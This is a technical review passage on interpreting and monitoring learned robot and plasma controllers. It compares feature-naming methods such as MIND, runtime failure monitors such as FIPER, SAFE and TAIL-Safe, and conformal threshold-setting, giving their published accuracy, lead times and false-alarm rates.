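| LingBot-VLA, simulated | Lifting a pot with two arms; pressing a bell | The last 80 of 200 episodes |
| π0.5, simulated | Four tasks, with objects moved and turned so that 30 percent of attempts failed | New layouts |
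| π0.5, physical arm | Placing a pot and its lid on a stove; stacking two cups inside a third | Five attempts per task |

On OpenVLA, names for both states and decisions were confirmed on the unseen tasks. The same rule confirmed no names when the researchers applied it to single neurons, random directions or an untrained network. On the physical arm, features at the end of the instruction had confirmed names for 14 concepts in the stove task and 6 in the cup task.

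### Testing whether the policy uses a feature

A correct name shows only that a feature occurs together with what it names. To test whether the feature affects what the policy does, researchers clamp it, holding its strength at a chosen value while the robot runs. Ahmed and colleagues used 1.5 times the highest value seen in training. The table shows the share of steps in which OpenVLA moved the arm in the named direction, for five of the 14 movements they tested.

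| Movement | No clamp | Named feature clamped | Other features clamped | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along +x (Spatial) | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Up (Object) | 14% | 100% | 13% | 11% |
| Turn (Goal) | 14% | 92% | 14% | 18% |
| Down (Spatial) | 34% | 68% | 33% | 40% |
| Down (Object) | 35% | 54% | 20% | 31% |

For 12 of the 14 movements, the clamp raised the share from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. This is strong evidence that those features can drive the arm, but weaker evidence that they caused any particular failure, because in ordinary operation a feature never stays above its usual maximum for a whole run.

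On π0.5, clamping the feature named "+x" had the opposite effect, lowering the share of steps along +x from 36 to 6 percent. Probes trained for the same decisions also pointed the wrong way, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to a naming mistake. The feature still predicted the movement correctly, but an engineer who strengthened the feature to correct the robot would have made the error worse.

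When Swann and colleagues strengthened a π0.5 feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the simulated arm hovered over the object without picking it up. They also found that many features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues activated groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, activating the "fast" groups produced arm movements 28 percent larger on average than activating the "slow" ones.

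Jin and colleagues started from the robot's behaviour rather than a list of concepts. Their program finds the points where the arm's path changes, groups them into recurring events such as grasps and releases, and ranks features by how sharply their activity changes around those events. They then set the top features to zero, one at a time. On OpenVLA, this lowered success from 68 to 49 percent on average. Success was 64 percent when they zeroed features chosen for high activity and 69 percent when they zeroed random ones, so timing helped to identify the features that affected success.

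The results on π0.5 were harder to interpret. Removing single features from its image-and-language part changed almost nothing, while removing almost any highly ranked feature from its movement-generating part reduced success to near zero. Such a collapse shows that the robot depends on the feature, but it doesn't show what the feature represents. In another test, amplifying a randomly chosen feature made the arm lift a bowl about 6 centimetres higher without causing a failure. Scaling features on a physical arm also changed how closely it approached the requested objects, but the researchers limited the scaling because strong changes could cause large, dangerous movements.

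### A gripper that closes too early

Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and its gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. An onlooker can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or issued the closing command too soon. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the difference with six features and made-up values, taken while the arm is still descending:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
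| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

The feature "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off, so MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. If the policy had instead judged the bowl to be closer than it was, "gripper near the bowl" should also be on. The diagnosis would help predict failures because it suggests watching for closing commands that occur without "gripper near the bowl", which normally activates first. A wrong position estimate would instead suggest checking the camera.

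An inactive feature doesn't prove that the network lacked the information, because a feature can be named for a concept yet miss up to 95 percent of the cases where that concept is true. On the physical arm, probes detected every concept in the network's activity, including many for which the autoencoder had no named feature. The names are also based on the gripper's actual position, not the position represented in the policy, and the two differ in exactly the failures that this diagnosis is supposed to tell apart.

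Real alarms are harder to interpret than the one in the illustration. In one OpenVLA run, the alarm came at step 66. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30 percent of the evidence and a forward movement 13 percent. The largest share, 32 percent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, and that inactivity doesn't identify a specific mistake.

### Does MIND detect failures better?

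MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on and off. A statistical model combines these numbers into a failure score. The comparison monitor used the raw activity and the same failure labels. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed in brackets by the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm.

| Policy and task | Raw activity | Named features |
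|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, physical arm, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, physical arm, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

The named features barely improve detection. On simulated π0.5, the 95 percent intervals for 0.991 and 0.988 overlap almost completely. The named features caught 99 percent of failures instead of 95 percent and halved the false-alarm rate, but with 77 failures and 88 successes in the test, each difference amounts to about three runs. A large improvement would have been surprising, because the autoencoder computes its features from the raw activity and can only make the information already there easier for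 a monitor to learn from and for people to read.

MIND's main contribution is therefore the explanation. With a linear score, the researchers can divide an alarm exactly among the concepts that contributed to it. They can't do this with the tree-based score that produced the 0.991. A language model then turns the record into a short note. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89 percent of its answers about what happened matched the record. But it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, compared with 16 for a mechanical rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their concepts don't cover the phases that distinguish one type of failure from another.

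The alarms on simulated π0.5 came a median of 10 steps after the start of the failure, compared with 25 for raw activity. The researchers estimated the start as the last moment the robot dropped the object, or the time by which 90 percent of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever came earlier. A decisive mistake could have happened well before that. The researchers left the frames before the estimated start of each failure out of the monitor's training, so it could not learn from them.

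For the same reason, it is unclear how to judge alarms that come before the estimated start. On two of the OpenVLA task groups, 29 to 38 percent of the raw-activity alarms came this early, compared with 7 to 21 percent for a version of MIND that combines several scores. Ahmed and colleagues take the lower share as a sign that MIND responds to the failure itself, but some of the early alarms may have been useful warnings.

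On the physical arm, 11 of 19 stove attempts and 14 of 22 cup attempts failed. The main monitors' results were consistent with guessing. The best of several alternative versions caught 8 of the 11 stove failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, with one false alarm in eight successes. Picking the best version after seeing the results makes those figures optimistic. On the cups, the best version caught all six of the second-cup failures it could score and none of the four first-cup failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to short recordings, because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

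### Are the features general or memorised?

A feature is more useful for prediction if it means the same thing in many scenes. Swann and colleagues sorted features into general ones, such as a feature active during grasps of many objects, and memorised ones, which respond to a particular episode or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand and trained a simple classifier on four statistics, including the share of episodes in which a feature was active. The classifier labelled 89 to 99.6 percent of features as memorised, depending on the model and its training data. This share was lowest for the most varied training data, which consisted of real-world recordings of over 1,500 tasks.

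Memorised features could be a warning sign, because a policy that relies on them in a changed scene may be repeating an old movement. Swann and colleagues suggest a monitor for this.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the result depends on how researchers extract the features. A VLA processes each moment as several hundred pieces called tokens, such as image patches, words and parts of the coming movement. Swann and colleagues mostly averaged activity over all tokens before training their autoencoders, whereas MIND encodes each token separately.

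*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) supports the concern about averaging. π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent when it received a reconstruction averaged over its 50 movement tokens, even though the autoencoder captured over 95 percent of the variation. Averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object and handling it. Another model, SmolVLA, worked equally well with or without averaging.

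The two sides disagree less than it seems. In MIND's main test on OpenVLA, at most 59 of the 16,384 features, or 0.4 percent, had names that still applied in new starting states. Swann and colleagues classified 0.45 percent of their OpenVLA features as general. The figures are not strictly comparable, since an unnamed feature may be general but represent a concept missing from MIND's list. Still, MIND shows that useful general features exist, but it does not show that most features are general.

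Grant and colleagues also looked for memorised movements directly. In simulation, they recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it during another. The robot followed the old path in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes. On a physical arm, the gripper still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials after the researchers had moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. They conclude that the policy ties its movements to fixed coordinates. However, in the simulated test they inserted the activity into the last two layers before the output, where the movement may already be nearly complete. A policy that had computed its movement from the original scene might produce the same replay. Their finding that π0.5 misses a basket moved by five centimetres is simpler evidence of fixed coordinates, and operators can use it to predict failures without looking inside the network.

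*Beyond Task Success* (2026) further divides general features into reactive features, which describe the present, and predictive features, which become active before a later phase or correlate with future actions. Predictive features are more promising for early warnings.

### Replacing the network with a readable controller

Engineers can also train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to copy the network's commands. If people only use the copy to explain the network, they have to trust that the two agree. At DIII-D's 4,000 commands per second, a copy that matched the network 99 percent of the time would still differ from it 40 times a second. The disagreements may be concentrated in the unusual states that precede a failure, where the copy had few examples to learn from. If engineers run the copy in place of the network, the two no longer need to agree, but the copy may control the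 machine less well.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) trains compact networks and extracts logical rules from their activity. *ATA* (2025) groups similar states into clusters and draws the policy as a graph, so a person who knows the current cluster can predict the action.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) points out that decision trees work poorly when the input is an image. An alternative is to explain decisions by example. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny et al.) describes a wrapper that forces an existing network to choose actions by comparing the current state with reference examples, and reports no loss of performance. People had to choose those examples by hand, whereas Vamshi and Yang's program selects them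 automatically from recorded runs, taking one real state to represent each type of action. Using one example per action keeps the explanation short, but it may reveal little about how the agent acts in a rare state that is far from all the examples.

### Do explanations help people predict failures?

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people understand an agent, mostly with games and other simple simulated tasks. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues divided 124 non-experts into four groups who watched an agent play a strategy game. The first group saw maps of the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent, the second saw bars showing the types of reward it expected, the third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

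In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants who received the new type of explanation predicted an agent's path significantly better than those who received none, but their advantage over those who received other types was not statistically significant. In the user study for *ATA*, its explanations raised the accuracy of people's predictions by an average of 35.7 percent. Kenny et al. found that their examples improved people's performance and their sense of when to trust the agent.

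These results suggest that explanations can help people predict what an agent will do, but predicting an ordinary next move is easier than predicting a failure that takes several steps. *xSRL* (2024) tested a more relevant prediction in studies with 270 participants in total, who judged whether the agent would reach its goal safely. In the test scenarios, the agent was under attack and sometimes had a safety patch.

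*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents a program designed to explain failures that involve several steps. The program starts from a crash and searches for a small change to the earlier actions that would have prevented it. It also checks whether the change would still work if other cars had behaved differently. Such an explanation could show operators when the last chance to intervene was. But the paper cites earlier research on other kinds of models in which explanations of this type may have increased false confidence.

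Explanations can also be wrong, particularly when a language model writes them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this risk in which 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them. Some of the explanations contained invented details. Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND's notes with the simulator's records, but did not test whether the notes helped anyone foresee a failure.

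### A small network with raw sensor readings

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on a learned plasma controller, and Anzalone's survey found no explanations for accelerator controllers that had been evaluated. The robot results may not apply to plasma controllers, because these are much smaller and receive measurements as input instead of pictures and words.

Small size makes one exact method practical. As long as no hidden unit in the DIII-D network switches on or off, the whole network reduces to

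u = (W₂DW₁)o + constant

where D keeps the units that are on and removes the others. The product W₂DW₁ is a table of 18 by 132 numbers that shows how strongly each coil responds to each reading. If engineers know how the readings change when the plasma rises by a centimetre, they can calculate the response of all 18 coils and compare it with that of the conventional controller. For the scalar plant, the same calculation would give the correction strength k, which an imitation score may not reveal. The table changes whenever a unit switches, so engineers would have to repeat the calculation for many plasma states. They would also need a model of the plasma to judge whether a given response is strong enough.

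Probes would be easy to train, because a simulator supplies the exact position, pressure and current of every simulated plasma. But the hidden layer is only one step away from the sensors, so a probe might recover the plasma's height from the activity just because the readings already contain it. Researchers should therefore compare every probe with one trained directly on the readings. Two plasmas with identical readings produce identical activity in this network, so no probe could tell them apart.

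The controller that Sonker and colleagues tested at DIII-D may be a better candidate for probing. Its policy receives 65 numbers, 32 of which are a learned summary that draws on recent history. A probe could test whether that summary encodes, for instance, that a heating beam is delivering less power than requested. The ITER-scale policy in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* has only seven inputs, all with a clear physical meaning, so a decision tree could be a readable substitute for it. A tree built on DIII-D's raw magnetic readings would be harder to read, because engineers would have to translate its rules about individual sensors into positions and shapes.

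An autoencoder would need a new list of concepts, such as "plasma close to the wall" or "coil near its limit", and enough recorded failures to train a monitor. Failures are expensive on these machines, and the recordings may be short because an interlock can end a run within milliseconds. MIND already had too little to learn from because the robot operator tended to end failing attempts after two seconds.

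## How early and how reliably can a monitor warn during a run?

Operators can monitor a controller as it runs even if they can't prove it safe or interpret its decisions. A runtime monitor computes a score from each new sensor reading, command or internal signal and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. As with interpretability, most of the recent evidence comes from robot arms, which can fail hundreds of times without much damage.

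### Detection and prediction

A monitor predicts a failure if its alarm comes while something can still prevent the harm, and only detects the failure if the alarm comes later. In the leaning vial example, an alarm while the arm is still overfilling the vial would be a prediction, but an alarm once the vial is slipping above the hotplate would be a detection, even though nothing is burning yet.

The useful measure is lead time, the interval between the alarm and the last moment when a response would work. Researchers rarely measure it, because finding that moment would mean repeating a run many times and intervening at different points, so they use substitutes. For example, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark on each video when the decisive mistake became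 apparent, or when a person would have taken over, and counted an alarm as early only if it came by that time.

Most other teams report the alarm time as a share of the run's length, which is less informative because it doesn't show how long before the failure the alarm came. Suppose runs last up to 60 seconds and the alarm comes after 30 percent of that, at 18 seconds. The reported figure is the same whether the robot drops its object at 40 seconds, which leaves the operator 22 seconds to act, or at 10 seconds, which makes the alarm 8 seconds late.

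### What a monitor can watch

A plant that has left its ordinary range usually produces unfamiliar observations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns what successful runs look like. Its network learns to turn ordinary observations into numbers that resemble random noise of a standard size. An unusual observation produces numbers that are too large, and their size is the failure score. An unfamiliar observation doesn't always signal danger, however. A robot trained only with white and grey towels sometimes still cleaned up a spill with a green one. A monitor of this kind can also miss a fault that produces ordinary observations. In the earlier test of a simulated ITER-scale plasma, a false energy reading settled at an ordinary value, and the monitor might have given it a low score from then on.

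Scattered or inconsistent actions are another warning sign. Many robot policies choose actions partly at random, so a monitor can request several proposals for the same observation and compare them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that compares successive plans instead. The policy plans a block of actions, carries out the first part and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. Sentinel's STAC score measures how much they disagree where they overlap. A robot can also fail while behaving consistently, so Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

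Disagreement among copies of a policy is a poor warning signal when the copies make the same mistake. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained five copies of a grasping policy and used the spread of their actions as a failure score. The score's AUROC was 0.525, barely better than guessing, because the copies tended to output the same wrong action.

A monitor with access to the agent's network can use the network's internal activity, as MIND does with named features. SAFE, an earlier monitor, trains a small network on the activity from successful and failed runs without naming features.

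The remaining approach is to forecast what a proposed action will cause. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks. The first scores the current camera images for signs of failure. The second predicts how the first network's summary of the scene will change if the robot carries out its next block of actions, then scores the predicted scene. Substituting actions from another run of the same task lowered the second network's balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67, which shows that its forecast depends on the proposed action. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good runs left alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

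TAIL-Safe looks further ahead. At each moment it computes a safety margin, h, from whether the robot can see the object, whether the scene looks like the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. It then learns to predict Q, the smallest margin over the rest of the run. Leaving out a discount for distant steps,

Q(t) = min(h(t), Q(t+1))

If the margins over four steps are going to be 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, then Q is already −0.2 at the first step, while the current margin is still a comfortable 0.6. Q can therefore warn of a multi-step failure early, provided that the network has learned to predict the fourth step.

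### How FIPER raises an alarm

FIPER combines unfamiliar observations with scattered actions. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, designed it to learn from successful runs alone. It works as follows:

1. Engineers record successful runs of the finished policy. Römer and colleagues used 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.
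2. Two extra networks receive the policy's own internal summary of the camera images. The first has random weights that never change. The second trains to reproduce the first one's outputs on the successful runs. On a familiar scene the two agree, but on a new one the second network has had no practice and they differ. The difference is the novelty score. This technique is called random network distillation.
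3. At the same moment, FIPER samples a batch of action blocks from the policy and measures how scattered they are. This is the action-chunk entropy.
4. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.
5. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

Entropy measures a policy's uncertainty better here than variance, the usual measure of spread, because a competent policy may have two good options. Suppose FIPER samples eight gripper positions and sorts them into bins 2 centimetres wide. If four lie 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and four lie 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 but the entropy is only 1 bit, because there are just two choices. If an uncertain policy instead spreads the eight positions evenly from −7 to +7 centimetres, one to a bin, the variance is only 21 but the entropy is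 3 bits.

The researchers provoked failures by changing the size, shape or position of objects. The alarm times below are given as a share of the maximum run length and cover only the failures that FIPER caught.

| Task | Setting | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes | Simulation | 0.66 | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | Simulation | 0.73 | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | Simulation | 0.71 | 32% |
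| Folding a rope into a pretzel | Real robot | 0.85 | 33% |
| Pushing a chair | Real robot | 0.96 | 27% |
| Average | | 0.78 | 30% |

Römer and colleagues report that FIPER predicted 91 percent of all failures. The same setting also flagged 35 percent of the successful runs. Other rules and thresholds gave different compromises:

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Average alarm time |
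|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Constant conformal limit | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score | Constant conformal limit | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score | Separate limit for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The monitor in the last row flags almost everything immediately. FIPER is usable because it requires both scores to be high, since many scenes are new but harmless and many policies hesitate before succeeding. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the window lengths and threshold type that worked best across these same tasks.

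They found that adding up a monitor's score over the entire run can improve accuracy, but mostly because failed runs last longer and so collect a higher total.

### Setting a threshold from past runs

Conformal calibration turns a score into an alarm with a known rate of false alarms. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the usual rule, which sets the alarm threshold at the score of the run ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past runs and α is the permitted error rate.

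Suppose an operator has 99 successful runs and accepts false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs. The operator sorts the highest scores from the 99 runs and, since 100 × 0.95 = 95, sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. If a new successful run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 percent chance. The operator can set this threshold without knowing how the controller or the plant works.

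A guarantee against false alarms over a whole run depends on setting the limit from each run's highest score. FIPER's first setting instead used a separate limit for each moment, chosen so that, for example, about 5 percent of good runs would exceed it at that moment. If a run had 20 independent moments, 64 percent of good runs would exceed a limit at least once. This setting caught 91 percent of failures, but it has no such guarantee.

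Under this rule, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent requires at least 19 runs, because with 18 the formula gives the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist. With ten runs, as in FIPER's real tasks, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

The 5 percent is an average over many possible sets of 99 runs. The true false-alarm rate lies between 2 and 9 percent for about nine sets in ten, and it is above 5 percent for 44 percent of sets. In simulations by Podolinsky and colleagues, thresholds set from the highest scores similarly met their target in only 57 to 71 percent of repeated experiments, even on tasks that the calibration runs had covered.

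Their own monitor, VLA-TuG, uses a stricter procedure that limits false alarms and missed early warnings together, with 90 percent confidence. If the data can't support both targets, the procedure returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. Whenever it did return one, both targets held on familiar tasks. An operator may find the lack of a threshold as useful as a threshold, because it shows before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

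### When new runs stop resembling the old ones

All of these guarantees assume that runs are exchangeable, meaning that the old runs and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as things that break this assumption in practice. The guarantees then no longer strictly hold.

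A small shift in scores can greatly change a monitor's error rates. Suppose the highest scores of good runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate is about 11.6. If a drifting sensor raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate jumps to 26 percent. The extra alarms are a nuisance, but operators will notice them. If the drift instead lowers every score by 1, false alarms nearly stop, so the monitor appears to work better even though it misses more failures.

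FIPER's conformal band had target false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent, but it flagged 16 percent of successful runs. The guarantee applied only to runs like those used for calibration, and the tests included successful runs with altered objects. FIPER also used the same runs to train the novelty detector and to set the threshold, which strictly speaking invalidates the guarantee.

Podolinsky and colleagues found that, on tasks missing from calibration, thresholds set from the highest scores met their false-alarm target in at most 21 percent of experiments. Their stricter procedure met it in 40 to 86 percent of the experiments where it gave a threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with the scores of successful runs looking much the same on familiar and new tasks. How well a threshold transfers to new tasks seems to depend on the score used, so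 operators would need to check this on their own machine.

A multi-step failure departs from ordinary operation. This doesn't weaken the guarantee about false alarms, which concerns only successful runs. But a threshold set from successful runs doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures.

### What each monitor needs, and when it warns

The monitors differ in how much work they require from the operator. SMARLA, which Zolfagharian developed alongside the search methods described earlier, estimates the chance of failure from the groups of similar states that a run has visited so far. TAIL-Safe needs the most preparation. Ahmed and Begum built a visual replica of the workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, then ran the policy in it about 500 times for each task. Roughly 40 percent of these runs failed, which gave the monitor examples of failure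 to learn from without requiring any failures on a physical robot.

| Monitor | Needs failed runs? | Access to the controller | Needs a simulator? | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | No | Image summary and repeated action samples | No | 30% of maximum run length |
| FAIL-Detect | No | Image features | No | 35%, in FIPER's tests |
| Sentinel | No | Repeated action samples | No | 42% for STAC alone, in FIPER's tests |
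| SAFE | Yes | Internal activity | No | 38 to 89% of run length, in ReAP's tests |
| SMARLA | Yes | The controller's ratings of its options | No | About halfway through a run |
| ReAP | Yes | Proposed actions only | No | 31 to 59% of run length |
| TAIL-Safe | Yes, simulated | Image summary and proposed actions | Yes | 410 milliseconds of lead time |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because ReAP counts a missed failure as an alarm at the very end of the run, while FIPER leaves missed failures out. Only TAIL-Safe gives an actual lead time, 8.2 control steps. Its false positive rate of 1.58 percent and false negative rate of 0.84 percent are for individual moments, not whole runs.

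Results also change when another team runs the test. In FIPER's own comparison, its balanced accuracy of 0.78 was well ahead of FAIL-Detect's main score (0.69) and STAC (0.68). When Liu and colleagues tried FIPER on a simulated robot controlled by OpenVLA, it had the best balanced accuracy of any monitor, 0.81, but its alarms came on average 81 percent of the way through. On a real robot, the results were:

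| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| SAFE | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| FAIL-Detect's main score | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| FIPER | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| STAC | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

FIPER did no better than guessing on the cloth task and matched the best monitor on the cube task. Each team's monitor tends to outperform the others in that team's tests, so an operator should expect somewhat worse performance than any published figure.

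The strictest test of timing gives the least encouraging results. Podolinsky and colleagues scored monitors by the share of failures caught before the decisive mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that flags runs at random as they begin scores 20. On simulated tasks that required an unfamiliar skill, VLA-TuG scored 39 and a version of SAFE scored 30. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, VLA-TuG scored 26 and the version of SAFE scored 25.

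VLA-TuG's advantage in simulation came partly from its training data. SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as an example of failure, including those after the mistake, so it partly learns what a failed scene looks like. VLA-TuG learns only from the moments before the mistake, which MIND's training left out.

### Guaranteeing a lead time

Limiting a monitor's false alarms does not limit how many failures it misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits missed failures. Its monitor stores states that people marked as errors and alerts whenever the current state is close enough to one of them. The probability that it stays silent when a person would have objected is at most a chosen rate. But an alert that comes only in the error state itself, when it may be too late to prevent a failure, still satisfies this guarantee.

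In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that lets the user set a lead time and a limit on how often failures may occur with less warning than that. They prove that the rate stays below the limit for any policy, if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. They also trained the monitor to keep false alarms low, and its false alarm rate came close to the lowest possible in small problems where they could calculate that minimum. They tested the monitor on a simulated walking humanoid and a simulated quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption, performance declined fairly gradually.

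For example, suppose an operator needs 40 milliseconds to respond and has recorded 99 failures. For each one, the operator finds the highest score the monitor reached at least 40 milliseconds before the failure, then sets the alarm threshold at the fifth smallest of these 99 scores. By the same rank argument as before, a new failure has at most a 5 percent chance of occurring without an alarm at least 40 milliseconds beforehand.

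The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that sounds at the start of every run would meet it. If some failures show no sign until 10 milliseconds before the end, the threshold must be low enough to catch them anyway, and ordinary runs will cross it too. The guarantee is therefore useful only to the extent that early signs distinguish failing runs from ordinary ones. It also requires recorded failures, which are expensive to collect on a large machine.

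### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 runs fail, and that a monitor catches 91 percent of failures and flags 5 percent of good runs. In 1,000 runs, it would catch about 9 failures and raise about 50 false alarms, so about one in six of its alarms would be correct.

Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. If π is the share of runs that fail, the chance that an alarm is right is

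π × (share of failures caught) / [π × (share of failures caught) + (1 − π) × (share of good runs flagged)]

The monitor in this example is better than FIPER, whose 91 percent came with a 35 percent false-alarm rate. The table applies FIPER's measured rates to the same 1,000 runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% caught, 5% flagged (invented) | 9.1 | 49.5 | 1 in 6 |
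| FIPER, separate limit for each moment | 9.1 | 346.5 | 1 in 39 |
| FIPER, conformal band | 7.2 | 158.4 | 1 in 23 |

This problem rarely appears in robot studies, because researchers arrange for many runs to fail. If half of all runs failed, 72 percent of the alarms from FIPER's first setting would be right. The same monitor therefore gives a larger share of false alarms when the controller is more reliable. Tokamaks have intermediate failure rates. At JET's disruption rate of 3 to 4 percent, about two in five of the hypothetical monitor's alarms would be right.

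The invented monitor stops about 5.4 good runs for each failure it catches, so it is worth using if a failure does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a needless stop. A fire easily meets that threshold, but a misplaced cup may not. With FIPER's first setting, the ratio rises to 38. This calculation leaves out the risk that operators may start to ignore a monitor when 38 of every 39 alarms are false.

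### Good separation, frequent warnings

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show that a monitor can perform very well in analysis and still be hard to use in practice. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the model's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. They trained a linear probe on the activations of one layer to detect the last steps before each failure.

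Within the failed runs, the probe ranked the final 15 steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A score that measured how much the actions varied under small image changes had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. But with a threshold, the probe issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode when the images were unaltered.

These two results are compatible. The threshold was set so that 5 percent of individual steps in the unaltered episodes exceeded it, rather than being based on the highest score of each run. Warnings were active for only 2.63 percent of steps, but in a 300-step episode that is about eight steps, enough for three brief warnings.

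Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. Mahato and Ren set the threshold using the same episodes in which they counted the warnings, so the count could be higher or lower on new episodes.

The AUROC is itself an optimistic estimate, because the training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar episodes. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They conclude that the experiment shows the information is present after the fact, but doesn't show that the probe can predict failures in new episodes. Anyone assessing a monitor should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per run, measured on runs that were not used to set the threshold.

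### From robot arms to faster machines

FIPER, FAIL-Detect, Sentinel, ReAP, TAIL-Safe and VLA-TuG have all run on physical robots or on recordings from them. The evidence from SMARLA, from Katz and colleagues and from Mahato and Ren comes entirely from simulation. TAIL-Safe has the most direct hardware test. The robot succeeded in all 50 runs of each of two tasks, compared with 20 to 25 percent of runs without TAIL-Safe. That result also depends on TAIL-Safe's automatic corrections, and it covers only objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. The replica of the workspace slightly overestimated success, since 8 percent of real grasp failures had looked like successes in it.

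None of these tests involved a plasma or a beam, where a monitor must first be fast enough. TAIL-Safe warned 410 milliseconds ahead, which is more than 13 times as long as the whole chain of events on NSTX. Liu and colleagues measured about 225 milliseconds for one evaluation by FIPER or STAC, including the policy's own computation, because both methods need repeated action samples. ReAP's image detector took 10 milliseconds. VLA-TuG adds 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor, which would fit within one 0.25-millisecond step at DIII-D. At PSI, where the controller acts every ten seconds, any of them would be fast enough.

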